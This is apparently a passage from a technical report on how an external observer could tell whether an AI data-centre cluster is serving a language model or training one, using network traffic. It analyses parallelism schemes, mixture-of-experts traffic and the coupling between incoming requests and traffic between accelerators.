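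Serving clusters also receive large transfers, because they have to load the weights of each new model an operator introduces. At an edge router, this would look much like a checkpoint transfer in the opposite direction. A single bulk transfer is therefore weak evidence of training. Repeated large outbound transfers, without the steady exchange of small messages that users generate, would fit training better.

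The number of outside addresses could also help tell serving from training, since a public service has many users and a training run needs only a few data sources. This works only if users connect directly to the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats the company's own network sites in other cities as part of the outside world. If users connect to one of those sites first, the edge router may record only a few long-lived connections that carry the traffic of thousands of people.

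### Testing whether requests drive the back-end network

Volume, direction and daily cycles don't always distinguish serving from training, so an observer should also use the coupling test, which compares traffic at the edge with traffic between accelerators. In a serving cluster whose replicas use the back-end network, more requests should lead to more back-end traffic shortly afterwards.

Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the number of bytes that arrive in requests during second *t*, minus the running average over the surrounding minute. Let *y<sub>t</sub>* be the same quantity for bytes on the back-end network. The correlation at a delay of *τ* seconds is

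*r*(*τ*) = Σ *x<sub>t</sub>* *y<sub>t+τ</sub>* / √(Σ *x<sub>t</sub>*² · Σ *y<sub>t+τ</sub>*²)

A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Serving should produce a clear peak at a short positive delay. Ordinary training should produce values near zero at every delay, because the timing of its steps does not depend on user requests. Subtracting the running average matters because unrelated activities can share a daily cycle. For example, engineers may start training experiments during the same working hours when users ask most of their questions.

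Even a weak relationship should be detectable fairly quickly. If each second were independent, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 1/√*n* after *n* seconds, or 0.017 after an hour. Real bursts last several seconds, so an observer would need a longer recording to reach the same precision.

An experiment by Lai and colleagues suggests that an observer who measures network traffic only at the prefill servers might miss a rise in user requests. They ran a small Llama model with prefill on two servers and decode on a third, and doubled the request rate from 8 to 16 per second for four seconds. The prefill servers immediately needed more computing power, but their network use stayed stable. Demand on the decode server rose after a delay, beginning with network traffic as it received KV caches. Lai and colleagues were studying when a service should add servers, and did not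 compare serving with training.

An inspector could make the test more reliable by sending their own requests, for example in bursts at random times, and checking whether back-end traffic increases after each burst. The bursts would have to be large enough to stand out from ordinary traffic. They would also make cheating harder, because an operator could disguise training by sending fake requests timed to match it, but could not predict when the inspector's requests would arrive.

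The test fails when requests come from inside the facility. A company may run its agents in the same building as its models, or its researchers may test a new model from nearby servers. The edge router then records almost none of the requests, even though the cluster is serving. Counting requests on the front-end switches can solve this if the observer knows which machines send them.

Comparing edge traffic with back-end traffic can also fail when a replica runs entirely inside one scale-up domain, because the back-end network has no traffic to compare. When the service is fully loaded, new requests wait in a queue while the accelerators continue at the same pace, so a burst at the edge may have no visible effect on the back end.

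A positive result doesn't show that the whole cluster is serving. If 1,600 GPUs serve users and another 200 train a model, the combined back-end traffic may still rise and fall with user requests. The observer would have to use flow records to identify groups of machines that communicate with each other, then repeat the test for each group.

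## Traffic inside one copy of a model

When a replica spans several accelerators, they exchange data during every forward pass. The size of each exchange depends on the number of tokens in the batch, which in a serving cluster can change from one pass to the next.

### How requests share a forward pass

Early serving systems put several requests in a batch and ran it until every answer was complete. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) explains that this wastes capacity, because short answers finish early and new requests can't take their places. The Orca system avoided this waste by introducing continuous batching.

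With continuous batching, users who are already receiving answers have to wait while the replica runs prefill for a new request. Prefill for a long prompt takes much longer than a decode step. For Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion weights, Agrawal and colleagues measured about 1,150 milliseconds for a prompt of 4,000 tokens and about 200 milliseconds for a decode step shared by 32 requests. In one system they tested, some of these waits lasted several seconds.

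Chunked prefill shortens the wait by cutting long prompts into pieces. The operator sets a token budget, the largest number of tokens allowed in one forward pass. The software first adds one token for every request in decode, then the next piece of any prompt it has already started, and fills the remaining space with new prompts. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, also prioritizes decode and turns on chunked prefill by default where it can. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide suggests a budget of around 2,048 tokens for smooth decoding and more than 8,192 for the highest throughput.

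Suppose a replica has a budget of 2,048 tokens and receives three requests. Request A has a 1,000-token prompt and a four-token answer. Request B arrives during the first pass with a 3,000-token prompt. Request C arrives during the second pass with a 500-token prompt and has a three-token answer.

| Forward pass | Tokens from A | Tokens from B | Tokens from C | Total tokens | Size of each message |
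|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (whole prompt) | – | – | 1,000 | 16 MB |
| 2 | 1 | 2,047 (first chunk) | – | 2,048 | 34 MB |
| 3 | 1 | 953 (rest of prompt) | 500 (whole prompt) | 1,454 | 24 MB |
| 4 | 1, then A leaves | 1 | 1 | 3 | 48 KB |
| 5 | – | 1 | 1, then C leaves | 2 | 32 KB |
| 6 | – | 1 | – | 1 | 16 KB |

The last column is for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Inside the model, each token is a list of 8,192 numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden size. At two bytes per number, a token takes up 16,384 bytes, or 16 KB. When accelerators combine their results within a layer, the message contains one list for every token in the pass:

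message size = tokens in the pass × hidden size × bytes per number

The messages shrink by a factor of nearly 500 between the third and fourth passes. Message size changes less on a busy replica. With 100 requests in decode, for example, a pass without prefill has messages of 1.6 MB, about a twentieth of the size at the full budget.

### Traffic from tensor parallelism

With tensor parallelism, the accelerators combine their partial results in one all-reduce at the end of the attention block and another at the end of the feed-forward block. A model with *L* layers therefore needs 2*L* all-reduces per forward pass. (When an operator uses expert parallelism in a mixture-of-experts model, all-to-alls carry the feed-forward part of the traffic.)

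vLLM adds one more all-reduce at the start of the pass. The model has an embedding table, which gives the initial list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and vLLM divides this table among the accelerators. Only one accelerator has the entry for a given token. The others contribute zeros, so the sum gives everyone the right entry. At the end of the pass, a smaller operation called a gather collects the scores for possible next tokens.

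Xu and colleagues combine these operations in a formula for the traffic from one request:

*V*<sub>TP</sub> = (2*L* + 1) × (*S<sub>p</sub>* + *S<sub>d</sub>* − 1) × *h* × *b* × 2(*t* − 1)/*t* + *S<sub>d</sub>* × (*v*/*t*) × *b*

Here *S<sub>p</sub>* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *S<sub>d</sub>* the number in the answer, *h* the hidden size, *b* the bytes per number, *t* the number of accelerators and *v* the vocabulary size. The first part of the formula covers the all-reduces and the second covers the gathers. The software subtracts one token because the last token of the answer never goes back through the model.

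The factor 2(*t* − 1)/*t* comes from the ring all-reduce, a common method in which each accelerator sends data only to its neighbour in a ring. Each accelerator sends (*t* − 1)/*t* of a full message while the group adds up the partial results, and the same amount again while the finished sums are passed round the ring. The all-reduce part of *V*<sub>TP</sub> is therefore the amount a single accelerator sends.

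Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so each forward pass needs 161 all-reduces. The following figures assume that eight accelerators share the model:

| | Decode step for eight requests | Prefill of a 2,363-token prompt in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduces | 161 | 161 |
| Size of each | 128 KB | 39 MB |
| Sent by each accelerator in the pass | 37 MB | 10.9 GB |

If these accelerators were in different servers, each with one 400 Gb/s port, the prefill traffic would take at least 0.22 seconds to send. The decode traffic would take less than a millisecond at full speed, but starting each all-reduce would add much more time. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured a start-up delay of about 33 microseconds and a transfer rate of 43 GB/s for decode-sized messages on two servers with eight Nvidia H20s each. At those values, 161 all-reduces of 128 KB take about 6.2 milliseconds, including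 5.3 milliseconds of start-up delay. The delay was the same within a server as between servers, which Liu takes as a sign that it comes from the software that launches the operation, not the cables.

To serve a request with this 2,363-token prompt and a 128-token answer, each accelerator sends about 11.5 GB. The user and the service exchange about 37 kB, based on the previous section's estimates of five bytes per prompt token and 200 bytes per streamed answer token. Each accelerator therefore sends about 300,000 times as much data as crosses the edge of the data centre.

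An observer who counts messages would mostly be measuring decode, even when prefill sends most of the bytes. Xu and colleagues conclude that decode dominates the volume of communication, because it generated 127 times as many operations as prefill in their tests. However, their prompts and answers were both 128 tokens long, so by their own formula the two phases sent almost equal amounts of all-reduce data. On the multi-model platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the average request had 5,850 prompt tokens and 412 answer tokens. Prefill would send about 93% of the bytes for such a request, unless the service had already stored results for part of the prompt.

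### Traffic from pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each group of layers sends its activations to the next group once per forward pass. For *p* groups, or stages, Xu and colleagues give the total as:

*V*<sub>PP</sub> = (*p* − 1) × 2 × (*S<sub>p</sub>* + *S<sub>d</sub>* − 1) × *h* × *b*

There are *p* − 1 boundaries between stages. The formula includes a factor of two because vLLM sent two tensors across each boundary in their recordings. They describe these tensors as keys and values, which is puzzling because each stage stores the keys and values for its own layers and does not need those of other stages. Avesani and colleagues count only one activation tensor per boundary in the forward pass of training. The true volume could therefore be half of what the formula gives, depending on the software.

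Across all accelerators, a message size of *M* results in 2(*t* − 1) × (2*L* + 1) × *M* bytes of traffic with tensor parallelism and 2(*p* − 1) × *M* bytes with pipeline parallelism. If both use the same number of accelerators, tensor parallelism sends 2*L* + 1 times as much. For Llama 3.1 70B on eight accelerators, a decode step for eight requests sends about 295 MB with tensor parallelism and 1.8 MB with pipeline parallelism.

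When an operator combines the two methods, most of this traffic can stay inside the servers. For example, Llama 3.1 70B could run on two servers of eight accelerators, with tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline boundary between them. The all-reduces then use NVLink, so the back-end switches don't carry them. Each accelerator in the first server sends one eighth of the activations to its counterpart in the second, and the second server's accelerators then share the pieces among themselves. Each back-end port carries two messages, which are 16 KB each in a decode step for eight requests and 4.8 MB each when prefilling the 2,363-token prompt.

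If the operator instead used tensor parallelism across all 16 accelerators, every one of the 161 all-reduces would cross the back-end network.

### Measurements on one and several servers

Xu and colleagues checked their formulas on a supercomputer with four H100s per server and servers connected by InfiniBand, a fast type of network. They used vLLM and sent one request at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, performed 65 all-reduces of 1 MB in prefill and 8,255 all-reduces of 8 KB in decode. Both counts match the formula exactly, with 65 all-reduces in prefill and in each of the 127 decode steps. The counts and sizes were the same whether two or four accelerators shared the model.

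Sending tensor-parallel traffic between servers slowed decode severely. Moving the smaller Llama 3.2 3B from four accelerators in one server to eight across two servers cut the time to the first token from 90 to 30 milliseconds, but raised the time for each later token from 0.86 to 11.56 milliseconds. The model performs 57 all-reduces per step, so each one took almost 0.2 milliseconds longer.

Pipeline parallelism between servers was slower than tensor parallelism across them in these tests. Llama 2 13B took 18 milliseconds per token with tensor parallelism across both servers, and 103 with tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline between them. A pipeline is a poor fit for a single request because only one stage works at a time. The tests also ran with vLLM's own all-reduce and some of its optimisations turned off, to make the measurements consistent. The message counts should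 apply to other clusters running the same software, but the delays may not.

*Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and batches. Its main experiments used a supercomputer with four A100s per server. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 4 to 32 accelerators and Llama 3.1 405B on 16 to 128, in batches of 8 or 32 prompts. The decode messages ranged from 128 KB, for 8 prompts on the smaller model, to 1 MB, for 32 prompts on the larger one.

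Adding servers brought little benefit. With tensor parallelism, the 70B model ran faster on eight accelerators than on four, but beyond 16 its total time stayed about the same or rose. For long answers, doubling from eight to 16 accelerators reduced calculation time but increased communication time by about 1.6 times.

The main cause was the all-reduce in NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library. For messages of 512 KB to 1 MB sent between servers, NCCL took 1.5 to 2 times as long as MPI, an older standard for supercomputers. Singhania and colleagues model the time for a ring all-reduce among *n* accelerators as:

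*T*<sub>ring</sub> = 2(*n* − 1) × *α* + 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *M*/*β*

where *α* is the delay of one transfer, *M* the message size and *β* the bandwidth between servers. With 32 accelerators, a message needs 62 transfers one after another, so for small messages the first term dominates. A tree all-reduce, in which results pass up a branching structure and back down, needs far fewer. For eight servers of four accelerators, their model gives six transfers inside servers and six between them.

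They also wrote a replacement for NCCL's all-reduce, which was up to 1.9 times faster on this supercomputer and up to 3.6 times faster on a second one with InfiniBand. It made the 405B model up to 1.72 times faster overall. Better software could make tensor parallelism between servers more common, which would give an observer more serving traffic to measure.

In most of these experiments, each batch finished before any new requests started. For a more realistic test, Singhania and colleagues replayed 1,000 requests from the BurstGPT recordings. When they limited vLLM to 32 requests at a time, prefills occurred in more of the passes, which made the messages in those passes larger. With a limit of 256, prefills finished earlier and more of the remaining passes contained only decode. An operator's settings can therefore change the mix of message sizes even when the users' requests stay the same.

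A link can also look underused while accelerators are waiting for it. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) found that communication took up 30 to 40% of decode time on a single server with eight A100s, even though the accelerators achieved only about 150 GB/s over links with a nominal bandwidth of 600 GB/s. In prefill, where messages are much larger, they still reached only about 250 GB/s. Low average bandwidth between accelerators is therefore weak evidence that they are working independently.

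### Why the pattern of an all-reduce reveals little

An observer with flow records might see accelerators exchanging data in a ring or a tree. NCCL chooses between these patterns partly by message size and the number of accelerators. In tests by Singhania and colleagues, it switched from a ring to a tree for 256 KB messages when there were more than 16 accelerators. For 1 MB messages, it always used a tree. Training runs also use both patterns. Avesani and colleagues describe rings as efficient for large tensors and trees as often better for small ones.

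Inside a server, serving software often uses methods other than the ring. According to *SiFAR* (2026), most serving programs use a one-shot or two-shot all-reduce when they need fast responses. In the one-shot version, each accelerator fetches the full set of partial results from each of the others and adds them up itself. With eight accelerators, each one receives seven full messages, four times the volume that the ring formula gives. The two-shot version splits the addition among the accelerators and then distributes the results, so it moves less data but needs an extra round of communication.

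The software again chooses its method by message size. In an example from *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026), four accelerators in an Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack use one-shot below about 1 MB and two-shot from there to 2 MB. Passes that mix prefill with decode can produce messages above the one-shot limit, so a replica may switch methods as requests arrive.

Operators can also compress the messages. *Communication Compression for Tensor Parallel LLM Inference* (Hansen-Palmus et al., 2024) reports compressing 16-bit activations to roughly a quarter of their size with little loss of accuracy. On eight L4 accelerators with relatively slow links, this cut the time to first token for Llama 2 70B from 1.07 to 0.52 seconds. On four A100s with fast links, the extra work of compression increased it from 0.09 to 0.15 seconds. Compression is therefore most useful on slow links, which often include the links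 between servers that an observer can measure. An observer who estimates token counts from message sizes without accounting for compression could be wrong by a factor of four.

### The same exchanges in training

*Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) contrasts the small, frequent messages of serving with the large gradient exchanges of training. That contrast is between tensor parallelism in serving and data parallelism in training. A training run that also uses tensor parallelism performs the same all-reduces in its forward pass as a serving replica, and two more per layer in the backward pass.

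These messages can be as large in serving as in training. If a training run for Llama 3.1 70B processes one sequence of 8,192 tokens at a time, each all-reduce contains 134 MB. A serving replica with a token budget of 8,192 sends messages of the same size whenever prefill uses the full budget. Messages of a few hundred kilobytes point more clearly to decode, because training on existing text processes whole sequences at once.

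Changes in message size are better evidence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* that the traffic of standard models without experts is predictable before training begins. They measured models with 39 to 145 billion weights and could calculate the size and number of messages between each pair of accelerators from the model's design and the form of parallelism. Traffic alternated regularly with computation. When each training step divided its data into *m* smaller batches, an accelerator went through *m* forward and *m* backward blocks of communication, and the transfers in these blocks took consistent amounts of time throughout training.

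Nobody can calculate a serving replica's sequence of message sizes in advance, because it depends on when users send requests and how long the answers are. The time between messages also varies. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that when a replica of Falcon-180B runs as a pipeline, a 4,000-token prefill that follows a decode step can leave a stage idle for about 950 milliseconds, because the two differ in processing time. Training pipelines also have idle periods, but they recur at the same points in each step.

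A fully loaded prefill server may not show this variation. If prompts are always waiting, chunked prefill can fill the token budget on every pass, so the messages are all the same size and arrive at a nearly constant rate. Regular messages therefore don't establish that the traffic comes from training, although irregular ones are evidence of serving.

The backward pass gives a more reliable test, especially at a pipeline boundary between servers. In an example by Avesani and colleagues, each boundary carries 50 MB of activations in the forward pass and 50 MB of gradients back in the backward pass. During serving, activations only need to travel forward. The last stage may have to send the chosen tokens back to the first, but these take up only a few bytes per request. Flow records therefore fit training if the transfers are nearly equal in both directions, and serving if they are large in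 one direction with almost nothing in return.

Serving sends activations only forward through the pipeline, while training also sends gradients back. Pipeline boundaries often lie between servers, so the back-end switches can record this difference. An operator could obscure it by giving each server two separate groups of layers, so that activations cross the same link in both directions. An observer would then need to check whether the order of the transfers reverses, as it does when gradients travel back.

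A replica that uses only tensor parallelism has no pipeline boundary, and an all-reduce sends data symmetrically around the group, so the direction of its traffic doesn't help distinguish serving from training. The volume of tensor-parallel traffic can also hide gradient synchronisation. In the training runs that Li and colleagues measured, tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the bytes sent between accelerators.

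The spacing of the all-reduces may still reveal a backward pass, because a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Avesani and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose accelerators perform an all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. A training run would alternate between these two rates while the message size stayed the same. A prefill server at full load would send equally regular messages but should not alternate between two rates.

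## Traffic between servers that share out a model's experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, all-to-alls can replace the all-reduces in the feed-forward half of each layer. They often cross the back-end network, because the largest models have too many experts to fit in one server. Of the kinds of traffic that serving produces, this is the most similar to training traffic.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

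DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the first three of its 61 layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, which processes every token. The routing network scores each routed expert for the token, and the eight with the highest scores process it. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

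With expert parallelism, a token's eight experts may be on eight different accelerators. The layer has two all-to-alls. In the first, the dispatch, the accelerator that ran the token's attention block sends a copy of the token's list of numbers to each chosen expert. In the second, the combine, the experts send their results back to that accelerator, which adds them up and continues with the next layer.

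The routing network chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so the amount of data one accelerator sends to another changes between layers and between forward passes.

### How much data the experts exchange

The size of each all-to-all follows from four numbers:

payload = tokens × experts per token × hidden size × bytes per value

DeepSeek-V3 has a hidden size of 7,168. It uses 8-bit numbers for the dispatch, and 16-bit numbers for the combine, where accuracy matters more. For one token:

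- dispatch: 8 × 7,168 × 1 byte ≈ 57 kB per layer
- combine: 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 115 kB per layer
- both, over 58 layers: 58 × 172 kB ≈ 10 MB

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each decode server in DeepSeek's own service generates 14,800 output tokens per second, or 1,850 per GPU. At 10 MB per token, each GPU would send about 18.5 GB/s (150 Gb/s). That is more than a third of the capacity of a 400 Gb/s port, and tens of thousands of times the traffic per GPU between the service and its users.

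The real figure could be slightly higher. DeepSeek-V3 can guess one extra token in each decode step, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 to 90% of these guesses are right. A wrong guess passes through the layers like any other token, so a service using this method sends 5 to 11% more data for each token that reaches a user.

Two savings can reduce the traffic. The simpler one is to use NVLink for copies that go to a GPU in the same server. If 144 GPUs share the experts evenly, this applies to about 6% of the copies and would lower the estimate from 148 to about 139 Gb/s. DeepSeek may not save even that much, because Zhao and colleagues say its online service sends all of the all-to-all traffic through the network cards, which leaves the GPUs free to calculate.

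Grouped sending reduces traffic further by sending a token across the network only once to each server, even when several of its experts are there. NVLink then delivers the token to the right GPUs, and the server adds up its experts' results before sending them back. DeepSeek also trained the model to choose each token's experts from at most four servers, in a cluster where each layer's experts fill eight. A token then needs at most four copies instead of eight, which halves the traffic.

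DeepSeek uses grouped sending for prefill, where the experts occupy only four servers. One of these already has the token, so at most three copies, or about 3.7 MB per token, cross the network. For decode, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes direct transfers between GPUs, which are faster for small messages but don't reduce traffic this way.

The formula also works for newer models. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) gives the dimensions of four models released since DeepSeek-V3. The last column below assumes the same number formats as for DeepSeek-V3, experts in every layer and no savings.

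| Model | Total weights | Experts per token | Values sent per copy | Layers | Data per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 3,584 | 93 | 16 MB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 8 | 6,144 | 78 | 11.5 MB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 6 | 7,168 | 61 | 7.9 MB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 6 | 4,096 | 43 | 3.2 MB |

A larger model does not always send more data per token. GLM-5.3 has less than half as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro but sends almost 50% more. Kimi K3 would send twice as much as the table shows if it didn't compress each token to half its hidden size before the dispatch.

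Some software does not use an all-to-all. *INC-MoE* (Stephan, Puscasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM by default sends every token to every accelerator in the group. Each accelerator then processes the tokens that need its experts, and a second operation adds up the results and returns them. With four accelerators, 64 experts and eight experts per token, this sends only about 9% more data than an efficient all-to-all, because nearly every accelerator needs nearly every token. With 144 accelerators, it would send each token to 143 destinations instead of eight. In a small group, an observer may therefore see a perfectly regular exchange even though the model has experts.

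### How operators arrange the experts

DeepSeek's original plan for V3 called for at least 32 GPUs in four servers for prefill and 320 GPUs in 40 servers for decode. In decode, each GPU would hold one expert. The routed experts would fill 256 GPUs, and the remaining 64 would hold extra copies of busy experts and of the shared expert. Each token would then have nine destinations instead of eight, which would raise the payload to about 11 MB.

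DeepSeek later settled on a smaller decode group. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), which summarises the company's description of its service, gives 32 GPUs for prefill and 144 for decode. Every GPU in this arrangement has its own copy of the shared expert, so each token only has to be sent to its eight routed experts.

The team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, reproduced this design on 12 servers with eight H100s each. LMSYS reports that the team tested the two phases separately, prefill on 32 GPUs and decode on 72. Each prefill server processed between 50,302 and 57,674 tokens per second, depending on prompt length. Each decode server generated 22,282 tokens per second, about five times as many as when the team split the model over 16 GPUs with tensor parallelism. The increase came mainly from putting fewer experts on each GPU, which left enough memory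 for batches four times as large.

That decode rate is about 2,785 tokens per second per GPU. By the formula, each GPU would send up to 222 Gb/s, more than half the capacity of a 400 Gb/s port. The vLLM team reports 2,200 tokens per second per H200 on an InfiniBand cluster, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. If all 2,200 are output tokens, each H200 would send up to 176 Gb/s.

None of this traffic would reach the back-end switches if the whole group fitted inside one scale-up domain. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) placed DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as V3, inside a single domain of 384 accelerators. Each accelerator contains two dies, and each die held one expert, so a group of 320 dies took up 160 accelerators. The system generated 1,943 tokens per second per accelerator, slightly more than DeepSeek's own service did.

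Operators also choose smaller groups, or avoid expert parallelism for part of the work. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* describes a service on H20 GPUs that splits every expert across the eight GPUs of a server during prefill. This moves more data than expert parallelism, but NVLink carries it, and the back-end network carries only activations between pipeline stages. For decode, the service spreads whole experts over 16 or 32 GPUs. The 16-GPU group generated 3.6 to 20% more tokens per GPU in tests with 16 and 32 requests per GPU, which LMSYS attributes to keeping more traffic inside each server. The 32-GPU group had room for twice as many long conversations.

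### Overlapping two half-batches

If accelerators had nothing to do while tokens travelled, they would waste much of their time. Zhao and colleagues estimate the delay for a decode step in which each GPU has 32 tokens, nine destinations for each token and one 400 Gb/s port, which carries 50 GB/s. The dispatch and combine in one layer together take:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

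Operators hide this delay by splitting each batch in half. While the GPUs calculate attention or run the experts for one half, the network carries tokens for the other. In Zhao and colleagues' best case, the GPUs calculate so fast that only the network limits the speed. The two halves then take 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers, so each user receives at most 67 tokens per second. A rack with 900 GB/s links between 72 GPUs would raise this theoretical limit to about 1,200 tokens per second.

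In the SGLang tests, overlap increased prefill throughput by 27 to 35%. It helped decode only when batches were large. With 256 tokens per GPU it raised decode throughput by 25.5%, but with 32 tokens it lowered it by 27% because the half-batches were too small for the GPUs to process efficiently.

Overlap fills in the gaps between exchanges and makes the traffic on each port steadier. It also doubles the number of exchanges, to 58 × 2 × 2 = 232 for a decode step with two half-batches. SGLang took about 100 milliseconds per step, so a new exchange began every 0.4 milliseconds on average, far too often for a byte counter to separate them.

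### Popular experts and uneven traffic

An all-to-all ends only when every accelerator has received all of its tokens, so the accelerator with the most incoming data determines how long it takes, as *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (2026) explains. *PROBE* (2026) points out that this accelerator is slow at three stages, because it receives the most tokens, has the most calculations to do, and has the most results to send back.

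Some experts receive many more tokens than others. Chen, Xin and Abdelmoniem (2026), in *Inference-Aware Congestion Control for Distributed MoE Inference*, cite earlier measurements in which the busiest of 16 experts received 5.56 times as many tokens as the least busy. Traffic is usually less uneven than computation. In tests with artificial routing choices, *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) found that the busiest GPU could have 1.9 times its fair share of expert computation. The data it received increased by a smaller factor, because a token travels to a GPU only once even if it needs several experts there.

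Operators reduce the imbalance by making extra copies of popular experts. In the SGLang tests, 32 extra copies and a better arrangement of the experts raised throughput by a factor of 1.49 in prefill and 2.54 in decode. These gains may be optimistic, because the team arranged the experts for the same kind of text it tested on. On a real service, the popular experts change with what users ask, so DeepSeek updates which experts it copies periodically, for example every 10 minutes.

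Rebalancing can send model weights across a serving cluster's network. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert in a layer has about 44 million weights, or 44 MB at one byte per weight. Replacing all 32 extra copies in all 58 layers would move about 82 GB, roughly as much as a single GPU sends in five seconds of decode. vLLM moves weights between accelerators without restarting the model, while SGLang can load them from each server's own memory or disk. Weights moving every few minutes don't prove that a cluster is training, since rebalancing also moves weights but, unlike training, leaves their values unchanged.

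Traffic can also be uneven for reasons other than popular experts. Baydamirli and Unat (2026), in *SigmaTrace*, recorded individual RDMA operations while DeepSeek-V3 ran on 16 H200s in four servers. The busiest server sent 2.13 times as much data as the least busy one. They split each expert across GPUs instead of placing whole experts on different GPUs, so the difference more likely came from uneven batches of requests.

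### Congestion when many senders share a destination

A popular expert can also cause congestion, because many accelerators send data to it at once. Most of the recent evidence on this comes from simulations.

*Incast-Free MoE Rate-Based Scheduling* (Cohen, Yallouz and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when each network card takes turns between its destinations. Suppose a card has a lot of data for one popular destination and a little for nine others. At first, the popular destination gets a tenth of the card's bandwidth. As the nine small transfers finish, its share rises until it gets all of the bandwidth. The same happens on the other cards at about the same time, so they all end up sending to the same few destinations.

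In Cohen and colleagues' mathematical model, *N* senders share an exchange lasting time *T*. At time *t*, the data arriving at the most popular destination is *N*<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> times what its link can carry. With 128 senders, that is about 11 times the link's capacity halfway through and 128 times at the end. A simulation with 128 GPUs and real routing choices from a Qwen model showed the same sudden rise in the last fifth of the exchange. Congestion control kept the switches' buffers from overflowing, but slowed the senders so much that some links had spare capacity. They propose giving each transfer a fixed share of bandwidth based on its size, which removed the problem in simulation. They have not yet built this into a network card.

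Chen and colleagues simulated 16 GPUs, with expert traffic and KV cache transfers competing for the same links. When they concentrated 35% of each exchange on one pair of GPUs, about twice the even share, the last GPU finished an average of 326 microseconds after the first. At 55%, the gap grew to 659 microseconds. When they gave priority to transfers that a GPU was already waiting for, both gaps fell to about 75 microseconds.

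Network settings also affect processing time. Yuan and colleagues ran 768 simulations of 32 GPUs processing 4,096-token prompts. Processing took 24 to 36% longer with one common method of Ethernet congestion control than with another. In their main set of simulations, GPUs spent 90 to 96% of the time waiting for communication. That share is probably too high for a real service, because the simulations did not reproduce the scheduling that production systems use to keep GPUs busy.

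Stephan and colleagues built a small testbed in which a separate accelerator stood in for a network switch. The switch copied each token and added up the results, so the servers no longer had to. For a small model on four emulated servers, this cut the time to first token by 20 to 33%. An observer would also see each server receive three times as much traffic as it sent during the dispatch, because it would send its tokens once and receive those of the other three.

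An observer could use congestion marks to find the busiest receivers in a group. If the busiest receivers change as users' requests change, the group is probably serving. The marks alone don't distinguish serving from training, because a training run with unbalanced experts would have the same bottlenecks.

### Why idle accelerators still take part

An accelerator with no requests of its own must stay in the group, because tokens from other accelerators may need its experts. vLLM runs a dummy forward pass on it so that it is ready to receive tokens in each layer. The whole group also has to wait for its slowest accelerator, so one long prefill can delay decode for every user of the group. This is a reason to run prefill and decode on separate servers.

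The accelerators in a group therefore move through the layers together. In DeepSeek's service, 144 GPUs in 18 servers would exchange data at the same time, even though they are answering unrelated requests. Simultaneous bursts across many servers show that the machines are synchronized, but they may not be training a model.

Serving can also include a regular all-reduce across the group. Before vLLM splits a batch into halves, all the accelerators run an all-reduce to check that splitting will help. This all-reduce needs to carry only a few numbers, so its small size distinguishes it from a gradient exchange.

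### Comparison with expert-parallel training

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the all-to-all exchange in prefill uses "the same method as in training". In both training and prefill, a token crosses the network once for each server that needs it. It arrives at the GPU that has the same position in that server as the sender has in its own, then travels over NVLink to the GPUs that hold its experts.

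The volume of traffic is also similar. In training, a token goes to at most four servers in the forward pass, and gradients follow the same routes in the backward pass. That makes up to eight copies, or up to 10 MB per token, the same as in decode without savings. Training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second for each GPU.

The table compares this with DeepSeek's service. The prefill rate is LMSYS's figure for prompts not already in a cache. The last row assumes that a GPU trains on one 4,096-token sequence at a time, and that serving batches consist of two halves of 8,192 tokens for prefill and 64 for decode.

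| | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that share the experts | 64 in 8 servers | 32 in 4 servers | 144 in 18 servers |
| GPUs that each one reaches over the network | 7 | 3 | up to 143 |
| Tokens per second for each GPU | 1,540 | 4,030 | 1,850 |
| Data per token | up to 10 MB | up to 3.7 MB | up to 10 MB |
| Traffic per GPU | up to 123 Gb/s | up to 120 Gb/s | up to 148 Gb/s |
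| Dispatch data for one destination | about 15 MB | up to 59 MB | about 25 kB |

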